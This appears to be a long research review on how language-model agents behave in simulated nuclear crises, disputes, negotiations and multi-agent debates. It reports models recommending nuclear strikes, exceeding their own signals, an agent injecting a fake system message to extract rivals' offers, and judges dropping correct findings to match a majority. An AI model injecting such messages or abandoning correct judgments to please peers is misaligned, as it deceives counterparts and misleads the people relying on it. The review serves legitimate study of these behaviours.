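When Gemini made its forecast for turn 19, its most recent information about GPT-5.2 was that it had signaled a nuclear threat but not made one. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 had "a consistent pattern of 'say-do' gaps" and feared Gemini's nuclear superiority. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack (100).

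GPT-5.2's reasoning was mostly about the deadline. It wrote that it was losing on territory, that turn 19 had to prepare for turn 20, and that Gemini would probably expand its own nuclear strikes. It chose strikes "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident turned them into an attack on cities, and Gemini lost. GPT-5.2's signal had accurately stated its choice, but Gemini received it only after both sides had moved.

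Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, though perhaps not intentionally. The reasoning quoted from turn 19 doesn't mention that reputation, so planned deception seems unlikely. A simpler explanation is that Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to stay restrained because it had been so far, but the approaching deadline made its past behavior a poor guide to what it would do next.

Claude made the same mistake in a 12-turn game. On turn 11 it led by almost four points and thought GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat. Claude predicted a nuclear test, but GPT-5.2 threatened to attack major cities (850) and won. Claude's reading had worked well in the games without a deadline, where it beat GPT-5.2 all three times.

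The record of betrayals could also drive escalation, but Payne didn't run any games without it. The record preserves an opponent's unexpected aggression but not its unexpected restraint. An accident can also look like a betrayal, since the opponent sees only an action that went beyond the signal. The prompts asked models to consider explaining their accidents, but no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

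The models learned little from their opponents' betrayals. When Claude acted at a level between 200 and 500, it went further than it had signaled 70% of the time. According to Payne, its opponents failed to adapt even though they could see this.

### What the rules and roles contributed

Payne finds it "somewhat alarming" that no model ever made a concession. But the side that escalates more gains territory, so a concession usually means losing ground. The rules also don't let the sides negotiate a settlement that both would prefer to continued fighting. The models couldn't see the numbers on the escalation ladder, but they could see the territory balance after each turn. People trying to win this game would probably avoid concessions too.

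The assigned roles also encourage escalation. The first leader worries about looking weak, and the second is "prone to dramatic gestures" and has a high tolerance for risk. In one scenario, both sides read that their allies will defect if they back down. Gemini was partly repeating its role when it described its unpredictability as a tool, because the second leader's profile calls him unpredictable.

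Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how much any of them would escalate in a different role. Similarly, a difference between two partisan agents doesn't show how hostile either would be without its persona.

The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In one of the four deadline scenarios, the models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation. The scenarios without a deadline contain nothing so direct. Payne acknowledges that these differences make it impossible to isolate the effect of time.

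The evidence is mixed on whether the deadline itself makes GPT-5.2 escalate. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in both of its games even in the mildest deadline scenario, a competition over mineral deposits. Payne also mentions, without giving figures, that when a deadline was not enforced, GPT-5.2 held back even after being told that survival required striking first. However, in the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, the side that was slightly behind never went above 125, even though it knew the game could not go past turn 40. A final turn may matter only when the instructions make losing sound disastrous.

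### Separating the deadline from the story

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the effect of a known end date on its own. In each period, two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends after any attack. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, attacking gives an agent a better result in any one period whatever the other does, but both prefer peace to a mutual attack. Four models, including GPT-5, played 20 games each in every condition.

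| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send messages | 42.5% |

Game theory predicts that agents who know when the game ends will attack early. In the tenth and last period, neither agent has any future cooperation to protect, so both should attack. If they expect that, the ninth period is their last chance to strike first, and the same reasoning carries back to the first period. The models' private explanations often followed this logic.

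But very little of this was escalation. In games with an unknown end, wars began after an average of 0.02 peaceful periods, so almost all of them started in the first period, before either agent had done anything to provoke the other. Almost all wars in the games with messages also started in the first period, before agents could read any messages. The drop from 65% to 42.5% therefore came mostly from agents knowing that they could communicate, rather than from what they said.

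Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the live opponent. The model advises a country in a ten-round board game. The first nine rounds are already written, and the model chooses only the move for the last. Only its side has nuclear weapons, and using them wins the game at once, with no possible retaliation. The prompt says that the country's leaders expect to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics. This table gives the share of 30 runs in English in which each model launched a nuclear strike.

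| Model | Losing badly | Even | Winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only Claude Opus 4.6 reserved nuclear weapons for when it was losing. GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when it was about to win. This complicates Payne's explanation that certain defeat overcomes GPT-5.2's trained restraint, since an instruction to win and a weapon that carried no risk were enough here.

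Jensen and colleagues left out the instruction to win. They gave eight models, again including GPT-5.2, 76 crisis scenarios and asked them to choose among recommending no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its responses. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

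The researchers then added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased GPT-5.2's combined rate of nuclear threats and use by only 4.2 percentage points, and the largest increase for any model was 8.3 points. Alarming language alone therefore doesn't seem enough to produce the jump in the tournament, although a single question is a much weaker test than a long crisis. The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of these prompts.

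The same model recommended nuclear use almost never, in about two thirds of games, or every time, depending on the set-up. The two extremes came from tests without a live opponent, so a model can choose nuclear weapons without an exchange of hostile moves.

### When peace is an option

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tests newer models in a war game that can end by agreement. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches in which each side tried to destroy the other's base. They could mine uranium for a bomb, send messages, and propose a ceasefire or peace. Nuclear strikes decided 85% of the matches. The models made many diplomatic proposals, but only one match ended in peace.

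The scoring helps explain why. A win is worth 3 points, peace is worth 1, and a defeat or mutual destruction is worth nothing. If p is a model's chance of winning, then fighting on is worth

3 × p

points on average. This is more than peace offers whenever p is above one third. Two evenly matched models each expect 1.5 points from fighting, so both do better to refuse. The prompt also presents peace only as a way to "force a draw". To find out whether models would settle, a draw would need to be worth more than 1.5 points to each side.

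Models sometimes look for a compromise when a test allows one. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses to the crisis scenarios. Across all the topics in the study, these answers tended to combine the listed options or add conditions, for example by proposing diplomacy backed by pressure.

Changing the instructions can also raise or lower escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its measure of escalation covers military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric and leaving the alliance. Priming the models with coercion increased escalation in all eight, while framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced it. The clearest test of Payne's result would change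 only the game's scoring, so that both sides did best by ending the crisis early.

### Are these crises like partisan arguments?

In these games, going further than the opponent is often the way to win, so harsh moves don't show that an agent has become hostile. Partisans online, by contrast, can answer an insult with a worse one even when they gain nothing by it. The games also measure actions rather than anger, which can be studied more directly in experiments on commercial disputes.

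The evidence that agents provoked each other is mixed. In Payne's alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went above 125. When it played Claude in the same scenario, Claude reached 575. But GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in that scenario, so the escalation was mostly one-sided rather than a spiral.

Payne also reports that opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and concludes that nuclear threats rarely deter. The other 75% include turns in which the opponent stayed at the same level, so they aren't all retaliation. To know whether the threats made matters worse, one would also need to know how often opponents de-escalate after conventional moves.

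It is also unclear whether people would have behaved better. Payne compares the models with the historical record, in which no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945. But real leaders have to consider real deaths, unlike players of a game. A fair comparison would have people play the same game, with the same roles and rules. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison of this kind, using six models in simulations of four real crises. The models' choices resembled people's at first but diverged in later rounds. The models' explanations emphasized stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning.

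Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models are evidence about models and can't replace wargames with human players. They think the models escalate because of the text the models were trained on. Classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it.

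This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, since models trained on much the same texts almost never recommended nuclear use to Jensen and colleagues. Touchent's work offers some indirect support for the explanation. With English prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate in the easily winning position was 93% when it was told to reason in English, 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese, and 40% when it wasn't told which language to reason in. Touchent suggests that Japanese text associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. But the models that launched almost every time in English, such as GPT-5.2, did so in Japanese too.

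## Bargaining, disputes and hostile tone

A refund dispute is a better test of anger than a simulated nuclear crisis, where a harsh move can be good strategy. Researchers have also put thousands of people through the same dispute, which allows a comparison with agents. The agents sounded angrier than the people did. But the angriest model always reached a deal, and most of the hostility in this research came from the agents' instructions.

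### How people's disputes escalate

*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of role-played disputes with 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries. One participant plays a buyer who ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The other plays the seller and is told that the jersey matched the listing and that all sales are final. Each is also told that the other has posted a nasty review. They then chat about the refund, the reviews and who should apologize. After eight messages, either can walk away, which the researchers call an impasse.

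About 18% of the disputes ended in an impasse, even though an impasse paid a bonus of only 70 cents and a good deal could pay up to $3. In CaSiNo, a similar collection of negotiations over camping supplies, 3.5% did. Hale and colleagues explain that people who fail to make a deal can look for another partner, while people in a dispute are already in a relationship that has gone wrong. Earlier research suggests that anger can win concessions in deal-making but provokes retaliation in disputes.

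GPT-4o scored the anger in every message from 0 to 1. Buyers generally started out angrier than sellers. In disputes that ended in an impasse, sellers responded with anger and buyers became angrier still. In disputes that ended in agreement, sellers did not respond with anger, and buyers calmed down.

Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, found that compassion could spread in the same way. In the 2,025 disputes they analyzed from the collection, sellers who reached an agreement expressed more compassion at the start, and buyers returned it. The impasse rate was 6% in the quarter of disputes with the least frustration and 33% in the quarter with the most.

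Nobody assigned the sellers to be calm or angry, so these patterns don't prove that a seller's anger caused the impasse. Some buyers may have made demands that both annoyed the seller and ruled out a deal. Participants also rated their frustration after they knew how the dispute had ended. But the successful and failed disputes began to diverge almost immediately after the first exchange, which fits a spiral that starts with the seller's reply.

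### The same dispute between agents

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 of the human conversations with simulations in which pairs of agents acted out the jersey dispute, 250 times with each of four models. Each agent's prompt described its personality in 15 adjectives, three for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness. Words like "very" and "a bit" set the strength of each trait. Personalities and priorities occurred in the same proportions among the agents as among the human participants.

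An older language model, trained to recognize emotions, scored the anger in each message from 0 to 1.

| | Average anger | Ended with someone walking away | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 13% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 22% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 18% | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 53% | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0% | 7.3 |

GPT-4.1 came closest to people in how much anger it expressed, how that anger rose and fell, and how much the two speakers picked up each other's wording. Its average anger was still more than one and a half times the human level. People also differed more from one another than copies of any one model did.

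Kwon and colleagues sorted what each side wrote by whether it appealed to interests (what someone needs), rights (rules and fairness) or power (threats and accusations), with further categories such as proposals and facts. Claude came closest to people in strategy, using these categories in nearly the same proportions.

Among the four models, more anger did not mean more failed disputes. Claude was the angriest but never walked away, while Gemini was only slightly angrier than the GPT models and failed to reach agreement in more than half of its disputes. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but an angry tone seems to be a weaker sign that a dispute will fail when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a person.

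The agents can also be angry from the start. In one of Claude's published conversations, the first four messages all scored between 0.89 and 0.98 for anger. The score then fell to 0.15, rose to 0.96 and fell again to 0.10 as the two sides made a deal. The early anger probably arose because the instructions already contained the wrong jersey, the sick nephew and the insulting reviews.

Some of the anger may be measurement error. In the same conversation, the buyer thanks the seller for offering to remove a review and says that a refund isn't necessary if the seller will please apologize. The classifier gave this message 0.87 for anger. It may be scoring complaints as hostile even when the tone is polite, which would make agents that keep restating their complaints look angrier than they are.

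These averages don't show whether one agent's anger provokes the other's. A better test would give the seller agent an angry and a calm version of the same complaint, leave tone out of its instructions, and compare its replies.

### Agents with instructions to be toxic

In two studies of incivility, the researchers decided in advance which agents would be rude. In *The High Cost of Incivility*, Mangold (2025) had pairs of agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B debate topics such as whether to ban gambling. In some debates, both agents were told to be constructive. In others, one was told to be mildly toxic (sarcastic and smug) or moderately toxic (condescending and rude). A debate ended when an agent wrote "convinced" or when a third agent, the moderator, decided that the two agreed.

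Debates between two constructive agents took an average of 9.40 arguments. Debates with a mildly toxic agent took 11.30, and those with a moderately toxic one took 11.75, increases of 20% and 25%. Mangold also tried a heavy level of toxicity, with open insults, but dropped it because the model refused too often.

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, repeated the experiment with two smaller models that did produce heavily toxic debates. These debates were 74% longer than constructive ones with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and 143% longer with Mistral 24B. Length didn't always increase with toxicity, though, since Mistral's mildly toxic debates were 83% longer than its constructive ones and its moderately toxic debates only 58% longer.

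The toxic agents also won more often, in 60–64% of their debates with Llama and GPT-OSS and about 75% with Mistral. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold call this a persuasive advantage, but winning only means that the other agent gave in. An agent instructed to dismiss opposing arguments as idiotic will probably be slow to write "convinced". That would make debates longer and help the toxic agent win, even if its insults persuaded nobody. The researchers could check this by adding an agent that is equally stubborn but polite.

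They also suggest that heavy toxicity may be counterproductive with GPT-OSS. However, the win rates they cite appear to compare the side arguing for a proposal with the side arguing against it, regardless of which was toxic, so those figures can't show whether heavy toxicity backfired.

The agent that opened the debate also had an advantage, winning 66–69% of the time with Llama and GPT-OSS and 58–62% with Mistral. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold offer two explanations. One is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the other party whatever the merits, which models may pick up when developers train them to please users. The other is anchoring, in which the first piece of information has too much influence on later judgments. They cite a study of simulated price negotiations in which the first offer anchored agents, though it had less effect on models that reason at length before answering.

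Because both agents read each other's arguments, sycophancy could explain the first speaker's advantage only if it affected the second speaker more. It might do so because the second speaker meets an opposing argument before making its own. The second speaker also gets the first chance to give in. Whatever the cause, a fair comparison between two agents has to let each open half the debates.

Neither study shows agents escalating on their own. One agent was rude because it had instructions to be, and the other had instructions to stay constructive. According to Mangold, the constructive agents restated their arguments, cleared up misunderstandings and tried to calm things down. They behaved like the sellers who didn't return the buyer's anger, except that their opponents had instructions not to calm down. The researchers counted arguments and wins but didn't measure whether the constructive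 agents became ruder, as they would in a spiral of escalation.

### Hostility when the other side can leave

Unlike the debaters, negotiating agents can often walk out on a toxic opponent, so a hostile agent can lose the deal. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a tournament for which 253 people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each one negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Through the software, the researchers told every agent that it could walk away. The first version of the study covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000.

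GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests. For outcomes such as the number of points an agent earned, the researchers then estimated

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

Here β₁ is the difference that one more point of warmth makes between equally dominant agents, and β₂ is the difference that one more point of dominance makes between equally warm agents. Separating warmth from dominance matters because an agent can push hard for its own side without being unpleasant.

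Warm agents reached more deals than cold agents in all the scenarios, but got less out of the deals they reached. In the rental and job negotiations, they still earned more points overall because the extra deals outweighed the worse terms. Dominant agents got more out of their deals than submissive agents.

A warm agent that gets less from each deal than a cold agent can still earn more on average if it closes more deals. In a made-up example where a failed negotiation earns nothing, a cold agent that gets 70 points from each deal but closes only 40% of its negotiations averages 0.4 × 70 = 28 points. A warm agent that gets 55 points from each deal and closes 80% averages 0.8 × 55 = 44.

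MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the agents. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and treat winning as all that mattered. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well for itself and left its counterparts satisfied.

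Agents could still gain by exploiting the other side. An agent named "Inject+Voss" sent its counterparts a fake system message asking them to list their planned offers, from opening to best and final. It claimed more value than any other agent but ranked in the bottom 4% for how satisfied its counterparts said they were. The tactic was deceptive rather than openly hostile, and it worked because language models tend to follow instructions.

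The tournament doesn't prove that warmth itself causes more deals, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. It also used only one small, now old model. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting warmth and dominance directly and pairing every combination with every other. Which combination works best, and how that depends on the opponent, is still unknown.

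In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the tournament's organizers, as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may put up with disrespect. This could help explain why toxic agents won debates while ruthless agents did badly in the tournament. An opponent that can't leave has to keep arguing or give in, much like the outnumbered agents that Piao and colleagues kept on a fixed network.

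Aggressive offers are a different matter from an aggressive tone. *Strategic Tradeoffs* makes this clear.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and Bayesian agents, which calculate their offers from probabilities, in the same trading games. The Bayesian agents gained the most by proposing aggressive trades, even though the others often rejected these offers. The language models traded more conservatively and gained about as much as the people did.

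In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament in which agents could only exchange freight prices, so tone played no part. Nine language models lost to the two strongest conventional programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The results of one of the other programs depended heavily on the available alternatives. Playing a freight carrier, it beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but when customers were scarce, the share of its negotiations that led to a contract fell from 62% to 16%.

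### AI mediators

If angry replies feed a dispute, a third party might be able to interrupt them. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested this with 164 people who played the seller in the jersey dispute. GPT-4o always played the buyer, because many human buyers don't show enough anger to need a mediator. The researchers randomly assigned each dispute an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator.

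Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most and step in after any message. For the AI mediator, a small version of GPT-5 rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10, and the full model wrote a message if the score was above 7.

After the AI mediator stepped in, the average level of anger, fear and sadness in the seller's messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human mediators produced no significant change. Hale and Gratch also tested whether emotions would have cooled anyway, since mediators tend to step in at heated moments. They had the small model mark where it would have intervened in the disputes without a mediator, and found no significant drop after those points.

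The evidence about anger alone is weaker, as the difference between the three conditions was not quite significant (p = 0.07). GPT-4.1 scored the emotions, and its scores agreed moderately with human ratings for anger but hardly at all for fear and sadness.

The calmer tone did not clearly prevent impasses. They occurred in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, but these differences could easily be due to chance. All three rates are far above the 18% in the original collection, possibly because the buyer was GPT-4o.

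Hale and Gratch also looked at joint value, the total points that the two sides earned. How much they can gain by trading concessions depends on how different their priorities are:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ × ‖s‖)

IP is integrative potential, and b and s list the points the buyer and seller assign to each issue. The fraction measures how similar the lists are. IP is 0 if both sides divide their points the same way and 1 if they care about completely different issues. For example, if the buyer only wants a refund and the seller only wants a bad review removed, both can get everything they want.

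As this potential rose, joint value rose more with the AI mediator than with the human ones. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056), though it was for the seller's points alone (p = 0.04). The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to step in, compared with 7% for the human mediators, so any gain in joint value may have come from better proposals as much as from calmer sellers.

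## Debates between models

Developers often have several models argue about a question, hoping to get a better answer. In this method, called multi-agent debate, each model answers, reads what the others wrote and answers again, usually before a vote. In other debates, the experimenter gives each model a side to defend. The two kinds of debate seem to have opposite effects. Models with an assigned side become surer that they are winning, while models that can change their answers usually end up agreeing.

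### Debaters that both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, debated six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. The two sides wrote at the same time, so a debater could read only its opponent's earlier speeches. After each speech, the debater placed a bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Its opponent usually couldn't see the bet.

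| Debaters | Average bet after opening speech | Average bet after final speech | Debates that ended with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies that see each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two copies that know their odds are exactly even | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

The error is clearest when a model debates its own copy. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to 100%. By the end, they added up to

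75.2% + 75.2% = 150.4%

which is even further off than the 128.2% after the opening speeches. When the models differ, one may really be the better debater, but the average over both sides should still be 50%.

People also overrate their chances. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of US college debaters, who on average put their chance of winning at 65%. The students' estimates varied far more than the models', with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the opening bets in debates between different models. This comparison doesn't show whether people also become more confident during a debate.

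The timing of the bets may explain part of the overconfidence, because a debater always bets just after writing its own speech and before seeing the reply. But the timing can't easily explain why the bets rise, since a debater has read none of its opponent's speeches at the first bet and two of them at the last. The rise could come from having to write more arguments for one side. To test this, an experimenter could have a model write all three speeches without an opponent.

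The debaters' instructions also affect how much their bets rise. When Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to consider why their opponent might win, the average bet rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%.

These bets measure whether a debater expects to win, not whether it believes its side is right. Prasad and Nguyen assigned the sides, and a debater can expect to win with a position it would otherwise reject. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' opinions before the debates and found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favored. But when models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the judge favored. A debater's arguments are therefore a poor guide to what it would answer if asked directly.

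### Groups that agree after one round

When models don't have to defend a side, disagreement can disappear almost at once. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from different companies judge whether pieces of code were correct. The models first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, each model saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, then voted again.

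The share of unanimous votes rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in the first of these rounds, and reached 99.3% by the third. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. In the first round, 96.3% of the judges' verdict changes were towards the majority they had just seen. One judge had correctly found a bug but gave in, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

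Before the debate, the majority of judges was wrong about 24 pieces of code, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22 and no judge dissented on any of them, so anyone using split votes to find doubtful cases would have missed all 22.

These figures cover only 291 of the original 600 pieces of code. Shu dropped a piece whenever a judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which happened much more often when the first vote was close. Agreement may therefore be less complete on the hardest cases.

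Shu repeated the first round with different information to find out what caused the agreement. This table covers the 280 pieces of code with usable results in every version.

| What judges received before voting again | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| First vote, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Only a request to take a careful second look | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
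| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

About four fifths of the increase occurred without any contact between the judges. The majority was usually right from the start, so most dissenters were wrong, and a second look probably let many of them correct their own mistakes. The other judges' reasons added only 4.3 points to the effect of their verdicts. But the verdicts still influenced which way judges moved. Even when the verdicts were random, 89.5% of changes were towards the majority verdict.

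*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) makes a similar distinction on exam questions. GPT-4o changed 2,436 answers after seeing only its peers' answers. In 55.1% of those cases, it also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 39.4%, it kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it, which is much better evidence of conformity. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 2,436 changes to peer influence.

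### When contact matters more

Contact between agents had a larger effect in Batra, Thukral and colleagues' *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026). They asked groups of three copies of a small model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B) 2,400 questions about facts, moral judgments and requests that a model might refuse. In the control, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's.

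The debates lasted twelve rounds on a subset of 600 questions. By the end, 94–99% of the groups that started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% in the control. Shu's judges resolved roughly 70% of their split votes by reconsidering alone. The difference may be due to the task, since a judge that reconsiders a yes-or-no verdict can switch to only one other answer.

The copies also became more likely to make the same mistakes. Batra and colleagues expressed this as the number of independent voters that would be worth as much as the three agents:

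n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. It ranges from 0, when they make mistakes independently and the group is worth three voters, to 1, when they are always right or wrong together and the group is worth one. After twelve rounds, groups that started out divided were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control. In the main three-round debates, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than in the control, depending on the model.

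Many agents seem to decide before writing any reasoning of their own. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the other messages. Among agents that changed their answer in the full debate, 48.5–65.4% already gave the new answer then, compared with 12.6–35.4% in the control. The reasoning agents write afterwards may therefore often justify a choice they have already made.

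Arguments can still sway agents. With Qwen, a peer's reasoning without its final answer shifted the agent's preference about twice as much as the answer alone. Shu found that reasons added little, but the real verdicts had already made almost 90% of the votes unanimous, which left little room for more agreement. Shu also showed judges only short excerpts.

Larger groups can fall into the same pattern. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small model debate difficult mathematics and science questions. In the most extreme case, agents adopted the group's most common answer 85.5% of the time. Conformity was high even when each agent saw only two others. On up to 32.3% of questions, at least one agent had found the correct answer but the group voted for a wrong one.

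### When a wrong majority gives way

Majorities sometimes correct themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of agents logic puzzles about characters who always lie, always tell the truth or can do either. The agents discussed one character at a time, then each decided whether to change its answer.

Agents that agreed with a correct majority kept their answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority they agreed with was wrong, stronger models corrected themselves more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, compared with only 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

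Such corrections were rare, but they had the strongest positive association with the team's final accuracy. This is partly to be expected, since a team whose majority is wrong has the most to gain. The teams also improved far more than Shu's panel, which started at about 92% and had little room to improve. On puzzles with four characters, the share solved rose from 17.3% to 69.3%. However, the puzzle teams also had many extra steps in which to think, and a supervisor such as GPT-5 settled ties. Without a run in which agents reconsidered alone, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from arguing.

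### Hostile words and unchanged answers

An agent's messages in a debate can become much more critical while its answer stays the same. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested this with 50 survey questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Groups of two or three agents first answered independently and then replied to one another. With each reply, an agent privately recorded its current answer and how much it agreed with the message it was replying to.

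Qian assigned a tone to each reply. For friendly replies, Qian instructed the agent to look for common ground and concede good points. For hostile replies, which were meant to be critical rather than insulting, Qian instructed it to test each position hard and not to agree without a substantive reason.

Across all set-ups, agents strongly agreed with the previous message in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones. This table shows the results for debates between two agents.

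| Agents | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, no set tone | Strong agreement, hostile | Answers changed per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Different GPT-5.6 models | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Models from different companies | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

Models ended the debate with the same answer they started with in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. Under hostile instructions, copies of Terra mostly said they leaned towards agreement, while models from different companies were more likely to lean towards disagreement. Only 9 of 7,797 replies strongly disagreed.

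The university question shows that an agent can criticize a message without disagreeing with its conclusion. Terra and another model, Inkling, both completely rejected the idea that education matters more for boys. Under hostile instructions, Terra attacked two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that a university education is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted the criticism and revised its reasons, but neither model had cause to change its answer.

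The agents probably agreed on many questions from the start, which would make changes less likely. Qian therefore ran another test, privately instructing one agent to oppose the conclusion of the message it was answering. Of the replies to that agent, 76.0% leaned towards disagreement, up from 25.7%. Yet the agents that received this opposition changed their answers in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates.

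Opposition made one model agree somewhat less with its own position. Qian asked Qwen3.8-27B to rate its earlier position from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Its average rating was 5.54 after reading a forced objection, compared with 6.76 after neutral filler text. Inkling's ratings hardly changed.

Agents sometimes change their answers when they concede. If one agent leaned towards disagreement and the other then strongly agreed with that criticism, the second agent changed its answer in 55–100% of cases, depending on the set-up. These percentages are rough because each set-up had only 16 to 20 such cases.

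### Opinion debates in which models do change sides

Other studies found that models change their answers much more often, even on questions with no correct answer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired models that had given opposite answers to a moral dilemma or a potentially unsafe request. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases and DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%. Claude 4 Sonnet and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B each did so in about 25%.

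Some of these changes could be due to chance. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, two answers from a model to the same difficult question differed 22.4% of the time, even with identical prompts and no peer messages. Geng and colleagues also made changes more likely by choosing pairs of debaters that really disagreed at the start. Their debaters had ten rounds to make their case, while Qian's forced opponents sent one message.

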